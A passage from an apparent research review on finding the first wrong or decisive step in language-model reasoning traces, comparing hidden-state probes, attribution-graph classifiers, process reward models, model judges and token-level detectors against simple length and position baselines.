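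The strongest single probe, called the pointer probe, read the hidden states of all the steps in a finished trace and gave each step a probability of being decisive. The researchers trained it on 8,971 traces with a labeled decisive step. They ran it ten times with the 4B model, once for each combination of five random seeds and two weightings of an additional training goal. With the 8B model, they tested only a probe that predicted the continuation shares, and calculated the decisive step from those shares.

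| Test | Traces | Probe's hit rate | Length rule's hit rate | Runs in which the probe won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, pointer probe, first weighting | 2,289 | 46.3% | 46.9% | 0 of 5 |
| 4B, pointer probe, second weighting | 2,289 | 45.2% | 46.9% | 0 of 5 |
| 4B, pointer probe, separately labeled traces | 818 | 42.9% | 44.6% | 0 of 5 |
| 8B, probe of continuation shares | 2,805–2,918 per run | 42.9% | 50.3% | 0 of 5 |

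The main result at 4B is closer to a tie than a loss for the probe. With the first weighting, the probe was 0.6 points behind the length rule, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 points behind to 1.4 points ahead. But a tie is a weak result for the probe, because it reads thousands of numbers per step and the rule needs only a count.

The 8B probe did clearly worse than the rule based on length, and adding statistics about the next token's probabilities lowered its hit rate to 40.5%. This is weak evidence about probes trained to find the step directly. The predicted shares were so inaccurate that predicting zero at every step would have given a smaller average error.

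The pointer probes seem to have contained some information beyond length. Averaging the predictions of five of them beat the rule by 2.6 points with the first weighting (interval 0.2 to 5.0). With the second, the lead was 1.7 points and the interval included zero. In each run, either the probe or the rule, but not both, hit in about a third of the traces. Their separate hit rates imply that at least one hit in roughly 63%. A reader with time to check two places could therefore use both predictions, although two well-chosen positions, one earlier and one later, might do just as well. The paper doesn't include that comparison.

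The scoring also favors the rule slightly. The researchers chose f to maximize hits within two steps, but used the probe's most probable step as its prediction. The middle of the five-step window with the highest total probability would be a better prediction under this scoring.

Position also explains most of a signal in the detection probe that looked promising. For the 8B model, the predicted probability of a correct answer was 0.035 lower at the decisive step than at the trace's other steps. The gap shrank to 0.005 when the decisive step was compared only with steps at similar positions.

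### Searching with continuations

The continuations that define the decisive step can also be used to search for it. A search can repeatedly halve the interval in which the trace becomes unrecoverable, testing only a few cuts instead of all of them. Subhnil and colleagues simulated this search at 4B with stored results. It came within two steps of the decisive step in 80.4% of cases and tested an average of 6.6 cuts per trace.

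This figure isn't comparable with the probes' 46%, because the search used the same continuations that produced the labels. New continuations would probably agree with those labels less often.

The search also takes a lot of computation. With four or eight continuations per cut, 6.6 cuts require 26 to 53 continuations of up to 4,096 tokens each. If these all run to full length, the search generates more than 100,000 tokens to examine a trace of at most about 16,000. Someone also has to know the correct answer to tell which continuations succeeded, so the method is suitable for producing training labels but not for checking the answer to a question nobody has solved.

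### Noisy labels and misplaced readings

When a label is based on eight continuations, one lucky success can change it. If one of the eight continuations after step 10 in the invented trace had succeeded, the success rate there would have been 0.125. The trace would then count as recoverable throughout and have no decisive step.

Subhnil and colleagues found signs of this noise in their data. Labels from 8 continuations agreed with labels from a larger number 64% of the time, and labels from 16 agreed 75% of the time. For 815 of the 4B traces that one set of labels counted as lost at one step, they also had a second, separately produced set, which assigned 84 of the traces to a different type. They consider noisy labels the main limit on their localization result. The small gain from averaging fits that view, since noise in the test labels can hide a modest improvement.

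The second problem was a programming error that made the software read the hidden states up to 512 tokens too early. In about half of the traces, the reading for the final step came from an earlier step. The researchers did not repeat the experiments with corrected positions. A shift of one step matters less for localization when a prediction two steps away can still count as a hit. Detection may have suffered more, because its score comes from the final step, where the model reaches its answer.

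All the results come from one model family on hard mathematics problems. A continuation that reaches the right answer by an invalid argument also counts as successful, so a ruined trace can look recoverable.

### Signs of failure in the first step

Yuan and colleagues report much more favorable results. For Qwen 2.5 3B, their probe used only the hidden state from the first step of each solution to predict whether the final answer would be wrong. Its AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that used the words of the same step. They tested the probe on only 89 solutions, and the 95% confidence interval for its AUROC ran from 0.634 to 0.840.

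Part of this signal could come from the difficulty of the question, as with Orgad and colleagues' classifier. Yuan and colleagues checked for this by generating five solutions to each of 50 problems. For the 3B model, 18 problems had both right and wrong solutions. The wrong ones had an average error score of 0.48 and the right ones 0.28, so the probe wasn't detecting only difficulty. For a distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with 14 such problems, the wrong solutions scored slightly lower than the right ones, which could be chance.

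The probe was less useful for choosing among solutions to the same problem. Using it to pick the best of 12 solutions from the 3B model gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for taking the most common answer.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates these two abilities more directly. Across questions, hidden states added only about 0.05 to the AUROC of a baseline that used token probabilities and features of the question. In pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe ranked the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, against 52% for the baseline. This result is encouraging for hidden states, but it concerns whole answers.

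Results also differ on how early the signal appears. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) reports that mathematical errors are almost as predictable from the first 5% of the reasoning as from all of it, but the predictor did not transfer between datasets. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) found an average AUROC of 0.63 from early steps and 0.83 from late steps for Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics. Yuan and colleagues saw both patterns. Right and wrong solutions differed most at the first step in their 3B model, while the difference grew along the trace in their 7B model.

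An early signal could help someone choose which traces to read or stop an attempt that is likely to fail. This doesn't conflict with Subhnil and colleagues' localization result, because Yuan and colleagues did not try to locate the faulty step. Yuan and colleagues' detection results look better partly because they compared their probe with a weaker text classifier, which used only the words of the first step, whereas Subhnil and colleagues' classifier used features of the whole trace. Results also varied by model, with the full-trace probe's AUROC on new problems ranging from 0.72 for the 1.5B model to 0.96 for the 3B model.

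### The geometry of a first error

In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) try to find the step where the first error occurs. They average the hidden states within each step, which turns a trace into a path with one point per step. They hypothesize that correct steps stay in a familiar region and move through it smoothly, while the first error causes a sudden departure. They measure how far each point lies from the points for correct steps, how fast the path is moving and whether it has changed direction.

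Alvarez and Baheri built two detectors. One, the "teacher", calculates these measurements relative to the correct steps of the same trace, so it needs labels for those steps even during testing. It identified the first error in 68.7% of cases on ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics solutions with the first wrong step marked. The steps labeled correct are those before the error, so this result can't represent what a usable filter would achieve. Alvarez and Baheri present it as an upper bound on the information in the hidden states.

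The "student" is a neural network that learns to imitate the teacher from the hidden states alone. These are its ProcessBench results beside those of simpler methods:

| Method | AUROC for wrong steps | First error identified |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.75 | 34.4% |
| Linear probe | 0.68 | 24.4% |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 46.3% |
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 43.2% |

The student had the best AUROC here but identified the first error less often than entropy did, even though Alvarez and Baheri write in their abstract that it beat the baselines. On PRM800K, a larger set of labeled mathematics solutions, the student scored 92.9% against 43.8% for entropy.

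The AUROC can be misleading because the researchers count every step after the first error as wrong. This puts all the correct steps in a trace before all the wrong ones, so ranking the steps within that trace by number alone would give a perfect AUROC of 1. The student reads the whole sequence, so it could learn the position of each step. The paper has no position or length baseline.

First-error accuracy has a different weakness. If it also gives credit for correctly reporting that a solution has no error, a method that rarely flags anything can score well. *ProcessBench* (2024) has equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, and many of those with right answers contain no wrong step. This might explain how entropy and perplexity could score above 40% despite a nearly useless AUROC.

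The student did not transfer well. It identified the first error in about 75% of cases when tested on hidden states from the model it was trained on, but in only 27% to 35% when they came from a different model. The figure fell to 9.7% when the researchers trained the student on the other three datasets and tested it on PRM800K. ProcessBench contains solutions by many different models, so the hidden states usually came from a model reading another model's work. This tests whether a model's hidden states reflect an error it reads, which is closer to verification than to an internal signal from the model that made the error.

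Subhnil and colleagues tried a simpler geometric score on traces their models had written themselves. They measured how far each step's hidden state was from those in correct solutions to the same problem. For the 8B model, this distance identified the decisive step with an AUROC of 0.56, while the step's relative position in the trace reached 0.74.

### Probes trained on a judge's step labels

*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for hidden states, using the same model family as Subhnil and colleagues. Ni and colleagues had a language model mark each step of about 32,000 solutions as right or wrong and trained a small transformer on the hidden states from all layers. On MATH problems, the best version had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.558 for Qwen3-8B without its thinking mode. A random ranking would score 0.173, the share of steps that were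 wrong, and the best uncertainty score that needs no training reached 0.257. In thinking mode, with each sentence as a step, the probe scored 0.676 for the 32B model and 0.312 for the 1.7B model.

This is a large gain over token probabilities for ranking steps, and no one had to label steps by hand. Labels from the judge, DeepSeek-R1, matched human labels on 95% of a sample from PRM800K and about 90% of a sample from other tasks. Ni and colleagues also found that scoring whole steps worked better than scoring single tokens.

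They don't show how much of the gain remains within a single trace. If the metric pools steps from all problems, as is usual, the probe can do better on it by giving every step of a hard problem a high error score. Their many baselines include several process reward models, which the probe often matches, but no rule based on position or length.

### Early mistakes and late losses

The studies also have different targets. Ni and colleagues, like Alvarez and Baheri, look for steps that are wrong in themselves. Subhnil and colleagues look for the step after which the model almost never recovers, which can be far from the step that contains the error.

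In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro mark the invalid passages in competition solutions by a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and people checked the labels. More than 85% of the points where the reasoning went from valid to invalid were in the first 30% of the trace. The median position of Subhnil and colleagues' decisive steps was 70 to 75% of the way through. The studies used different models and problems, but such a large gap probably arises mainly because they define the point of failure differently. A model can write a wrong formula early, remain able to correct it for several thousand tokens, and only then reach a step after which it almost never recovers.

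Zhu and colleagues also restarted the model from the last valid passage before each mistake. In somewhat more than 20% of failed traces, at least one new continuation reached the right answer. In the rest, avoiding that one mistake was not enough to reach the right answer in any continuation they sampled.

Errors appear even earlier when only checkable false statements count. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) searched failed solutions for false equations and found one in 32.9% of them. The false equation was in the first step in 51.6% of those cases, so a rule that always picks step 1 would be right in about half of them.

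A person who wants to correct the reasoning usually needs the original mistake, so the local definition fits that task better. The decisive step is more useful for deciding how much of a trace to keep before the model tries again. A probe that fails to find the decisive step could still be good at finding local mistakes, as the results of Ni and colleagues suggest some are. But the length rule also depends on the definition. With labels like those of Zhu and colleagues, the baseline rule would pick an early step, and neither Ni and colleagues nor Alvarez and Baheri report how such a rule would score on their data.

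## Judging a step from a graph of the model's computation

A probe reads the numbers a model has computed at some point without tracing how the model arrived at them. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tried to recognize wrong steps from how the model arrived at its predictions. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), builds a graph of the components that contributed to a prediction, summarizes it as a list of numbers and trains a classifier on those numbers. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

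### From a step to a graph to a score

Besides attention, each layer of the model has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers for each token separately. Zhao and colleagues trained a more readable substitute for every MLP, called a transcoder. It receives the same input and learns to reproduce the MLP's result from a large set of features, of which only a few can be active at once:

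f = TopK(ReLU(W₁x + b₁))

ŷ = W₂f + b₂

Here x is the input (4,096 numbers), f holds 131,072 features, and ŷ approximates the MLP's result. Training sets the values of W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and TopK keeps the 128 largest values and sets the rest to zero. Because so few features are active at a time, researchers can often label one, for example as "multiplication", by looking at the text that activates it.

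The nodes of the attribution graph are input tokens, active features and the most probable next tokens. An edge's weight estimates how much one node contributed to another. If a feature has an activation of 3 and each unit of activation raises a later feature by 0.2, the edge has a weight of 0.6. The software works backward from up to ten candidates for the next token and keeps at most 4,096 features. Zhao and colleagues then pruned each graph to the parts that carried most of the influence, for example 80%.

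Zhao and colleagues took the graph at the last token of the step, so it starts from the model's predictions for what comes next. In the pencil example, the graph for step 1 would trace what the model predicts after "158 pencils." The multiplication would appear only to the extent that it still affected that prediction. They compare the graph to an execution trace, the log of operations a program has carried out, but the comparison is loose for a number in the middle of a sentence.

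The summary of the graph includes the number of nodes, the average and highest activations, the number of features in each layer, the density of connections and the shortest path from an input token to a predicted one. It also includes two ordinary uncertainty signals, the probability of the top next token and the entropy. The classifier combines many small decision trees to turn this summary into an error score for each step.

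### The three datasets and their labels

Llama solved Boolean expressions made of "True", "False", "and", "or" and "not", arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and the GSM8K test problems. The larger Llama 3.3 70B, given the correct final answer in its prompt, judged whether each step was correct. For the synthetic Boolean and arithmetic tasks, a program supplied a second label. After each step, the researchers asked the model for the current simplified expression, and the program checked whether it had the same value as the original. They kept a step from these tasks only if the two labels agreed.

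Four of the researchers also labeled about 700 of the Boolean and arithmetic steps. The judge's labels matched their consensus on 84.1% of steps, and the researchers agreed with one another on 87.3%. Most disagreements were about steps after the first error in a solution, so Zhao and colleagues dropped all steps after that point. For GSM8K, where the judge was the only source of labels, they mention a manual review but give no agreement figure.

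This left 126,624 Boolean steps (0.2% wrong), 155,434 arithmetic steps (1.2% wrong) and 8,737 GSM8K steps (6.6% wrong). A fifth of the synthetic data was held out for testing, so the Boolean test set had only about 50 wrong steps.

### Results against simpler signals

The false-alarm rate here is the share of correct steps that a method flags when its cutoff is low enough to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

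| | AUROC: Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K | False alarms: Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRV | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 79% | 37% | 80% |
| Energy | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 95% | 74% | 86% |
| Highest token probability | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 95% | 85% | 92% |
| Chain-of-Embedding | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 92% | 63% | 96% |
| Linear probe | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 88% | 92% | 90% |

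Energy measures the overall size of the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. Chain-of-Embedding follows how the hidden state changes from layer to layer. It has two versions, and the one used here is the stronger on arithmetic.

CRV did best on all three datasets, but the baselines were weak. The probability-based scores used only the last token of each step, which in "make 158 pencils." would be the full stop. An average or minimum over the whole step would have been a fairer baseline. The linear probe could use any of 32 layers, but for Boolean and GSM8K the best was layer 0, the token embeddings. A probe on average embeddings can detect which words a step contains but not how they fit together. Ni and colleagues' more elaborate probe extracted far more information from hidden states, so CRV's lead over these probes doesn't show whether graphs contain more usable information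 than hidden states.

The shape of the graph also seems to matter less than the method's name implies. On arithmetic, removing all the connection and path features lowered the AUROC only from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the activation and influence statistics lowered it to 0.883. On GSM8K, plain logistic regression on the same summary reached an AUROC of 0.74, beating the decision trees.

### What the false alarms mean for a reader

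Suppose a person checks every step that CRV flags at the cutoff for 95% recall. For 10,000 steps with the error rates above, the workload would be:

| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 20 | 120 | 660 |
| Wrong steps flagged | 19 | 114 | 627 |
| Correct steps flagged | 7,901 | 3,664 | 7,436 |
| Steps read per error found | 417 | 33 | 13 |
| Steps read per error in random order | 500 | 83 | 15 |

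On arithmetic, the reader skips more than 60% of the steps and misses one error in twenty. On GSM8K, the reader still checks about four-fifths of the steps and finds one error per 13 steps checked, instead of one per 15.

Someone who reads from the top of the list and stops early would do better than this. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision on the way down the list, was 0.29 for arithmetic, compared with 0.012 by chance and 0.056 for the best baseline. For GSM8K, it was 0.14, about twice chance.

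### Graphs taken before the step

Zhao and colleagues also built graphs at the last token of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step being judged. With these graphs, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.86 on arithmetic and from 0.76 to 0.69 on Boolean expressions, but stayed at 0.70 on GSM8K.

The paper describes the later position as clearly and consistently better, but it does better in only five of the nine comparisons across datasets and metrics, including all three on arithmetic. The tie on GSM8K matters most for a filter. A graph built before the step exists can't reflect a slip made while writing it, but it can reflect a hard problem, a difficult point in the solution or an error already present in the model's plan. If this earlier graph gives the same AUROC as a graph of the finished step, the classifier may be recognizing where errors are likely rather than whether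 one has occurred. On arithmetic, the gain of 0.07 suggests that graphs of finished steps do contain some additional sign of an error.

### Transfer between tasks

A classifier trained on one task mostly failed on the others. These are the AUROCs, with the task used for training on the left:

| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
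| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Best baseline | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Only one of the six transfers, from arithmetic to Boolean expressions, beat the best baseline for its test set. Two scored below chance. The transfer from arithmetic to word problems scored only 0.57, although word problems involve a lot of arithmetic.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different patterns. The graphs could also differ for simpler reasons, such as text length. A word problem has more text than a bare expression, which changes the number of nodes and connections in both right and wrong steps, so a cutoff learned on one kind of text could be useless on the other. Training on all three tasks worked well for arithmetic and GSM8K but lowered the score on Boolean expressions by 0.11. Whatever the reason, anyone using the method on contracts or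 medical notes should expect to need labeled errors from that kind of text.

### Changing a feature to correct an error

For the expression (7*((5+9)+7)), the model added 5 and 9 to get 14, then multiplied 7 by 14 when it should have added 7 first. CRV flagged the second step. The most important inputs to CRV indicated an unusually high activation in a late layer. The researchers traced this to one feature in the last layer that was strongly associated with multiplication. They reran the model up to that point and set the feature to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

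In a second case, (-(5+(4*9))), the model treated the leading minus sign as a subtraction from −1 and answered −42. Increasing a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 and answer −41.

These cases show that particular features can affect which operation the model writes next, but they are weak evidence for the broader claim that CRV's error signatures cause errors. Zhao and colleagues report two successes, which they call a proof of concept. They don't give a success rate or test whether changing other features would have the same effect. In the first expression, addition was the only sensible operation left once multiplication was suppressed. The researchers also chose the features by interpreting what they represent, whereas the classifier uses totals and averages over the graph.

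A stronger test would apply a fixed rule to every flagged step and count the corrections. It would need two controls: zeroing a random feature that is equally active, and sampling the step again without intervening. It should also count how many correct steps the change breaks, because suppressing multiplication is harmful where the model should multiply.

### Use as a first-pass filter

Zhao and colleagues say CRV takes orders of magnitude more computation than probability scores or probes, and they do not propose it as a practical verifier. They give no time per step, but in their settings the graph for one step can have up to 4,096 features, handled in batches of 16, which would require about 256 backward passes through the model. A 40-step trace could need about 10,000 passes, whereas Wen and colleagues' adversarial score uses a single gradient for the whole response.

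Each model also needs its own set of transcoders. Zhao and colleagues trained theirs on 32 Nvidia H200 processors with 10 billion tokens of text. zsquaredz, in *TopK Transcoder Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct*, offers them for non-commercial use with a modified version of the Circuit Tracer software. According to Neuronpedia, a site for interpretability tools, the original software first supported two models of one and two billion parameters and later added Qwen3-4B. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, note that transcoder methods are typically restricted to short prompts. They built graphs that take less computation and can handle agent tasks averaging more than 12,000 tokens, but their method starts from a known wrong token and a known better one, so it can help explain an error after someone has found it.

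A deeper problem for ranking is that the CRV results pool steps from all solutions, so a score can do better by being high on every step of hard problems. The model correctly answered 95% of the arithmetic problems with three operators and 53% of those with ten. CRV kept its lead when Zhao and colleagues compared problems with the same number of operators, which removes part of this concern. They did not test how often the wrong step had the highest score in its own solution. That test would need the steps after the error, which they dropped, because without them the error is always the last step.

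If the pooled AUROCs held within a seven-step solution with one error, an average of about 0.5 correct steps would rank above the error in arithmetic and 1.8 in GSM8K, compared with three in random order. For a GSM8K word problem, computing graphs for all seven steps would therefore leave the reader about one fewer step to check before reaching the error.

Length may explain part of the signal. Zhao and colleagues single out the total number of active features as highly predictive on GSM8K. Each token can activate at most 128 features in each of 32 layers, so if the total covers the whole text so far, it roughly tracks the number of tokens. The paper has no length or position baseline.

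In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) reused the solutions and labels that Zhao and colleagues had released, but they built no graphs, so this is not a replication. A logistic regression on surface features such as step length, digit count and position reached an AUROC of 0.82 on arithmetic and 0.71 on GSM8K, compared with 0.92 and 0.70 for CRV. The comparison is rough because Cheung and colleagues used fewer arithmetic solutions and kept the steps after the first error, which makes position more informative. Still, on GSM8K the surface features did about as well as a graph of the model's computation. A process reward model scored 0.94 and 0.87 on the same data as the surface features.

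Their main experiment also shows that a pooled AUROC is a poor guide to how well a score works on a single trace. They kept each solution's steps from the start until a step's score crossed a cutoff. They set the cutoff so that at most 5% of solutions would have a wrong step in the kept part. On GSM8K, adding other features to the process reward model's score raised the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.88 but cut the share of steps kept from 82% to 63%. A false alarm near the start of a solution discards all the correct steps after it but barely changes the AUROC. The cutoffs also did not transfer well. With a scorer and cutoff fitted to arithmetic, 14.8% of GSM8K solutions had a wrong step in the kept part.

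Other work applies graph classifiers to whole answers. Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, used five graph statistics to detect Gemma 3 4B's false answers about images. Their AUROC was 0.68 on 150 answers, but this estimate is noisy, since their random baseline scored 0.55 rather than the expected 0.50. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) trains a neural network on attribution graphs to predict whether an answer is faithful to the documents the model was given. Both suggest that graphs carry some information about errors, but neither study looks for the wrong step in a trace.

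## Verifiers as the rival, and as the second stage

Using only the text, a process reward model found wrong steps in arithmetic and word problems better than the graphs Zhao and colleagues made from the same problems.

### How a verifier flags a step

A process reward model reads a solution once and gives a score at the end of each step:

rₖ = P(step k is correct | the problem and steps 1 to k)

The user sets a cutoff and treats the first step that scores below it as the likely error. Suppose the four steps of the pencil problem score 0.35, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70. A cutoff of 0.5 correctly flags step 1, which contains the wrong product. If that product had looked plausible and step 1 had scored 0.85, the same cutoff would pass the whole solution, and a cutoff of 0.82 would flag the correct subtraction in step 2.

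Most of these models read from left to right, so the score for step 1 can't reflect the absurd fraction in step 3. Wang and colleagues prove that when a verifier compares each step only with the text before it, two solutions can get the same verdict at every step and still differ in where a step first fails to support the next one.

A model judge is a general language model instructed to find the first wrong step. It receives the problem and the numbered steps, usually writes an analysis, and returns the number of that step or a code for "no error". Because it has the whole solution, it can use the fraction as a clue to the wrong product, but it may instead stop at the fraction and blame step 3. A single run doesn't rank the steps, but after eight runs one can rank them by how many runs named each.

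### Opus 5.5 on ProcessBench

ProcessBench, the collection of mathematics solutions on which Alvarez and Baheri tested their detectors, has become the standard test for verifiers. The verifier must identify the exact first wrong step in a faulty solution and flag nothing in a solution without errors. The F1 score is again the harmonic mean of the success rates on these two kinds of solution.

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge for labeling errors on 200 ProcessBench solutions. The model identified the exact faulty step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions, was within one step in 94, and correctly found no error in 97 of 100 sound ones. That gives an F1 score of 2 × 0.85 × 0.97 / (0.85 + 0.97), or about 0.91. The 95% confidence interval for the 85% runs from about 77% to 91%.

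Half of those solutions were faulty, far more than a reader would normally see. Suppose instead that 100 of 1,000 solutions are faulty and the judge's success rates stay the same. It would name the right step in 85 of the faulty solutions and raise 27 false alarms on the 900 sound ones. Even if it named a wrong step in each of the other 15, 85 of its 127 flags would be right. A reader would check about 1.5 flags for each error found, compared with 53 in the earlier example based on STIM's hit rate.

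But Theron gave the judge a worked reference solution and the correct final answer, which nobody has when checking the answer to a new question.

### Judging without the answer

In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested the same verifiers with and without the standard answer on ProcessBench and on OPV-Bench, their own collection of about 2,200 expert-labeled solutions. The table gives the share of solutions that each verifier judged correctly, either by naming the exact step where a flawed solution went wrong or by passing a sound one. Each verdict is the majority of eight runs.

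| | ProcessBench, with answer | Without | OPV-Bench, with answer | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 82.2% | 83.2% | 67.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 83.2% | 84.4% | 66.4% | 61.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.3% | 84.7% | 61.0% | 57.9% |
| OPV-32B | 80.1% | 80.9% | 78.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 77.2% | 76.7% | 55.4% | 55.1% |

On ProcessBench, the answer made almost no difference to these five, probably because a strong judge can solve such problems itself. On OPV-Bench, it helped every judge by 3 to 10 points. The process reward model in the last row gained almost nothing on either collection. Opus 5.5 might therefore do nearly as well on ProcessBench without a reference, though a worked solution helps more than an answer, so removing it could matter more.

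Wu and colleagues regard ProcessBench as saturated. Its solutions come from models that do not reason at length before answering and tend to make elementary mistakes. For newer traces, their verifier, OPV-32B, checks a summary that leaves out abandoned attempts and recalculations. This makes verification easier, but a reader still has to find the faulty line in the original trace.

### Hard2Verify

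Hard2Verify has 200 solutions to open-ended problems from advanced mathematics competitions, and people labeled every step. About 780 steps are wrong, roughly two in five. The benchmark's main score, Balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps a verifier flags and the share of correct steps it passes. Tossing a coin for each step would score about 50.

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports Balanced F1 scores of 83.9 for GPT-5.4, 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6, 71.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 69.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four models judged without a reference solution, and all have since been succeeded by newer versions. 81.7% of the steps Opus 4.6 flagged were wrong, but it caught only 62.5% of the wrong steps. Together with its Balanced F1, this implies that it passed about 90% of correct steps.

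According to the same paper, the strongest process reward models in the original Hard2Verify study scored between 35 and 60 on Balanced F1, so some did worse than a coin flip. A badly placed cutoff can cause a score that low even when the model ranks steps well. Balanced F1 may therefore underrate these models for a reader who only wants to know where to look first.

Wang, Singh and colleagues also combined weaker judges. Three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b listed errors independently, then either debated them or passed their lists to another judge to merge. This jury beat Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by up to 12 points. Debating cost 15.6% as much as running Opus 4.6, and merging cost 8% as much.

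A judge can also explain what is wrong, which no internal signal does. In another experiment, an open model retried 877 competition solutions that the jury had flagged. It reached the right answer in 71.2% of cases when it received only the step numbers and in 76.2% when it also received the diagnosis and its severity. A person would probably find the explanation useful too if it was correct, but the step labels in Hard2Verify don't test whether it is.

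### Missing steps and unstable verdicts

Suppose the pencil solution correctly multiplies 14 by 12, then divides the result, 168, by 6 without first subtracting the 48 pencils the school gave away. Both calculations are correct, so there is no wrong number for a token ranking to flag, and a verifier has to detect the missing subtraction.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how well models detect reasoning errors. They altered short chains of moral reasoning about images by deleting a sentence, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail. Then they compared three prompts for the judge model.

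| Prompt | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Inventions found | False alarms on sound chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether there is an error | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| Defines the three error types | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Also asks for missing premises | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

Defining the error types raised omission detection by 48 points with no additional false alarms. The 79% may overstate that prompt's performance, because Park and colleagues had screened their edited chains with a judge that used the same error types and redone any edit that failed. The third prompt, which asked for missing premises, raised detection by another 11 points but caused many more false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 chains had an omission and the rest were sound, it would find 11 more omissions than the second prompt and raise 270 more false alarms.

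The verifier's results also varied between runs. Park and colleagues ran it five times on each of 50 chains per error type. It identified the contradictions in every run but the omissions in only 28.4% of runs, and it missed 58% of the omissions in all five runs. These rates come from moral reasoning about pictures and may not carry over to algebra. Still, leaving out a justification is also a common fault in mathematical proofs.

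*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how judges overlook such gaps. Some repeat the flawed argument and accept it. Others invent the missing justification and pass the proof without noting that it needed repair. One of the paper's prompts uses this tendency by telling the judge to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial.

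Their judges' average accuracy on whole proofs, with sound and flawed proofs weighted equally, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The wording of the prompt could matter more than the model. A strict step-by-step prompt cut GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3% because it led the model to reject sound proofs. Naik and colleagues also used an automated search to find 12 prompts for gpt-oss-120b that together caught 137 of 140 errors, while the strictest one alone caught 108. But some of these prompts rejected up to 37% of sound proofs, so flagging every proof that any of them rejected would give a reader too many false alarms. A second set, with a vote among 12 runs, kept false alarms down and still improved on single prompts.

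### Asking the model that wrote the solution

The judge that needs the least extra compute would be the model itself, stating its confidence as it writes. Theron had four open models give two percentages after every step, one for the step and one for the solution so far. At the first wrong step, average confidence in the solution so far was still between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence in the solution fell there by ten points or more in at most 1.6% of cases for three of the models, and in 8.7% for the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B.

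Theron counted every step from the first error onward as wrong, so a rule based on step number would have done well. To remove that advantage, the comparison used only steps with the same number. The models' stated percentages then had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.561, so they were nearly useless for ranking steps in this comparison. The models had 7 to 15 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

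Models do better when they reread the finished text knowing that the answer is wrong. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models write one complete step at a time. When the answer was wrong, the same model chose a step as the first faulty one and restarted from just before it. The models corrected more solutions this way than when they saw the same text without step divisions and had to quote the faulty passage. A restart can succeed even from the wrong place, so corrected answers are only indirect evidence that the model found the error.

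### TokenHD, a detector for single tokens

A verifier can also score tokens. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained small Qwen3 models to read another model's solution and give every token a probability of being wrong. The detector, TokenHD, writes no analysis, so it needs much less compute than a judge that reasons first. It reads only the text, so its scores aren't an internal signal.

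To label the training data, four judge models quoted the passages they judged incorrect in about 49,000 solutions. One of the four, o4-mini, also matched the quotations to the exact words of each solution. The researchers then combined the four sets of labels, giving more weight to the more reliable judges. Two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3, labeled the test data.

On faulty solutions to 500 MATH problems, the 8-billion-parameter detector had a token F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall over tokens) of 64.6. Two of its teachers, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, scored 71.4 and 46.6, respectively. Even the smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 63.6. On sound solutions, the 8B detector left 98.7% of tokens unflagged, which still means an average of about six flagged tokens in a 500-token solution.

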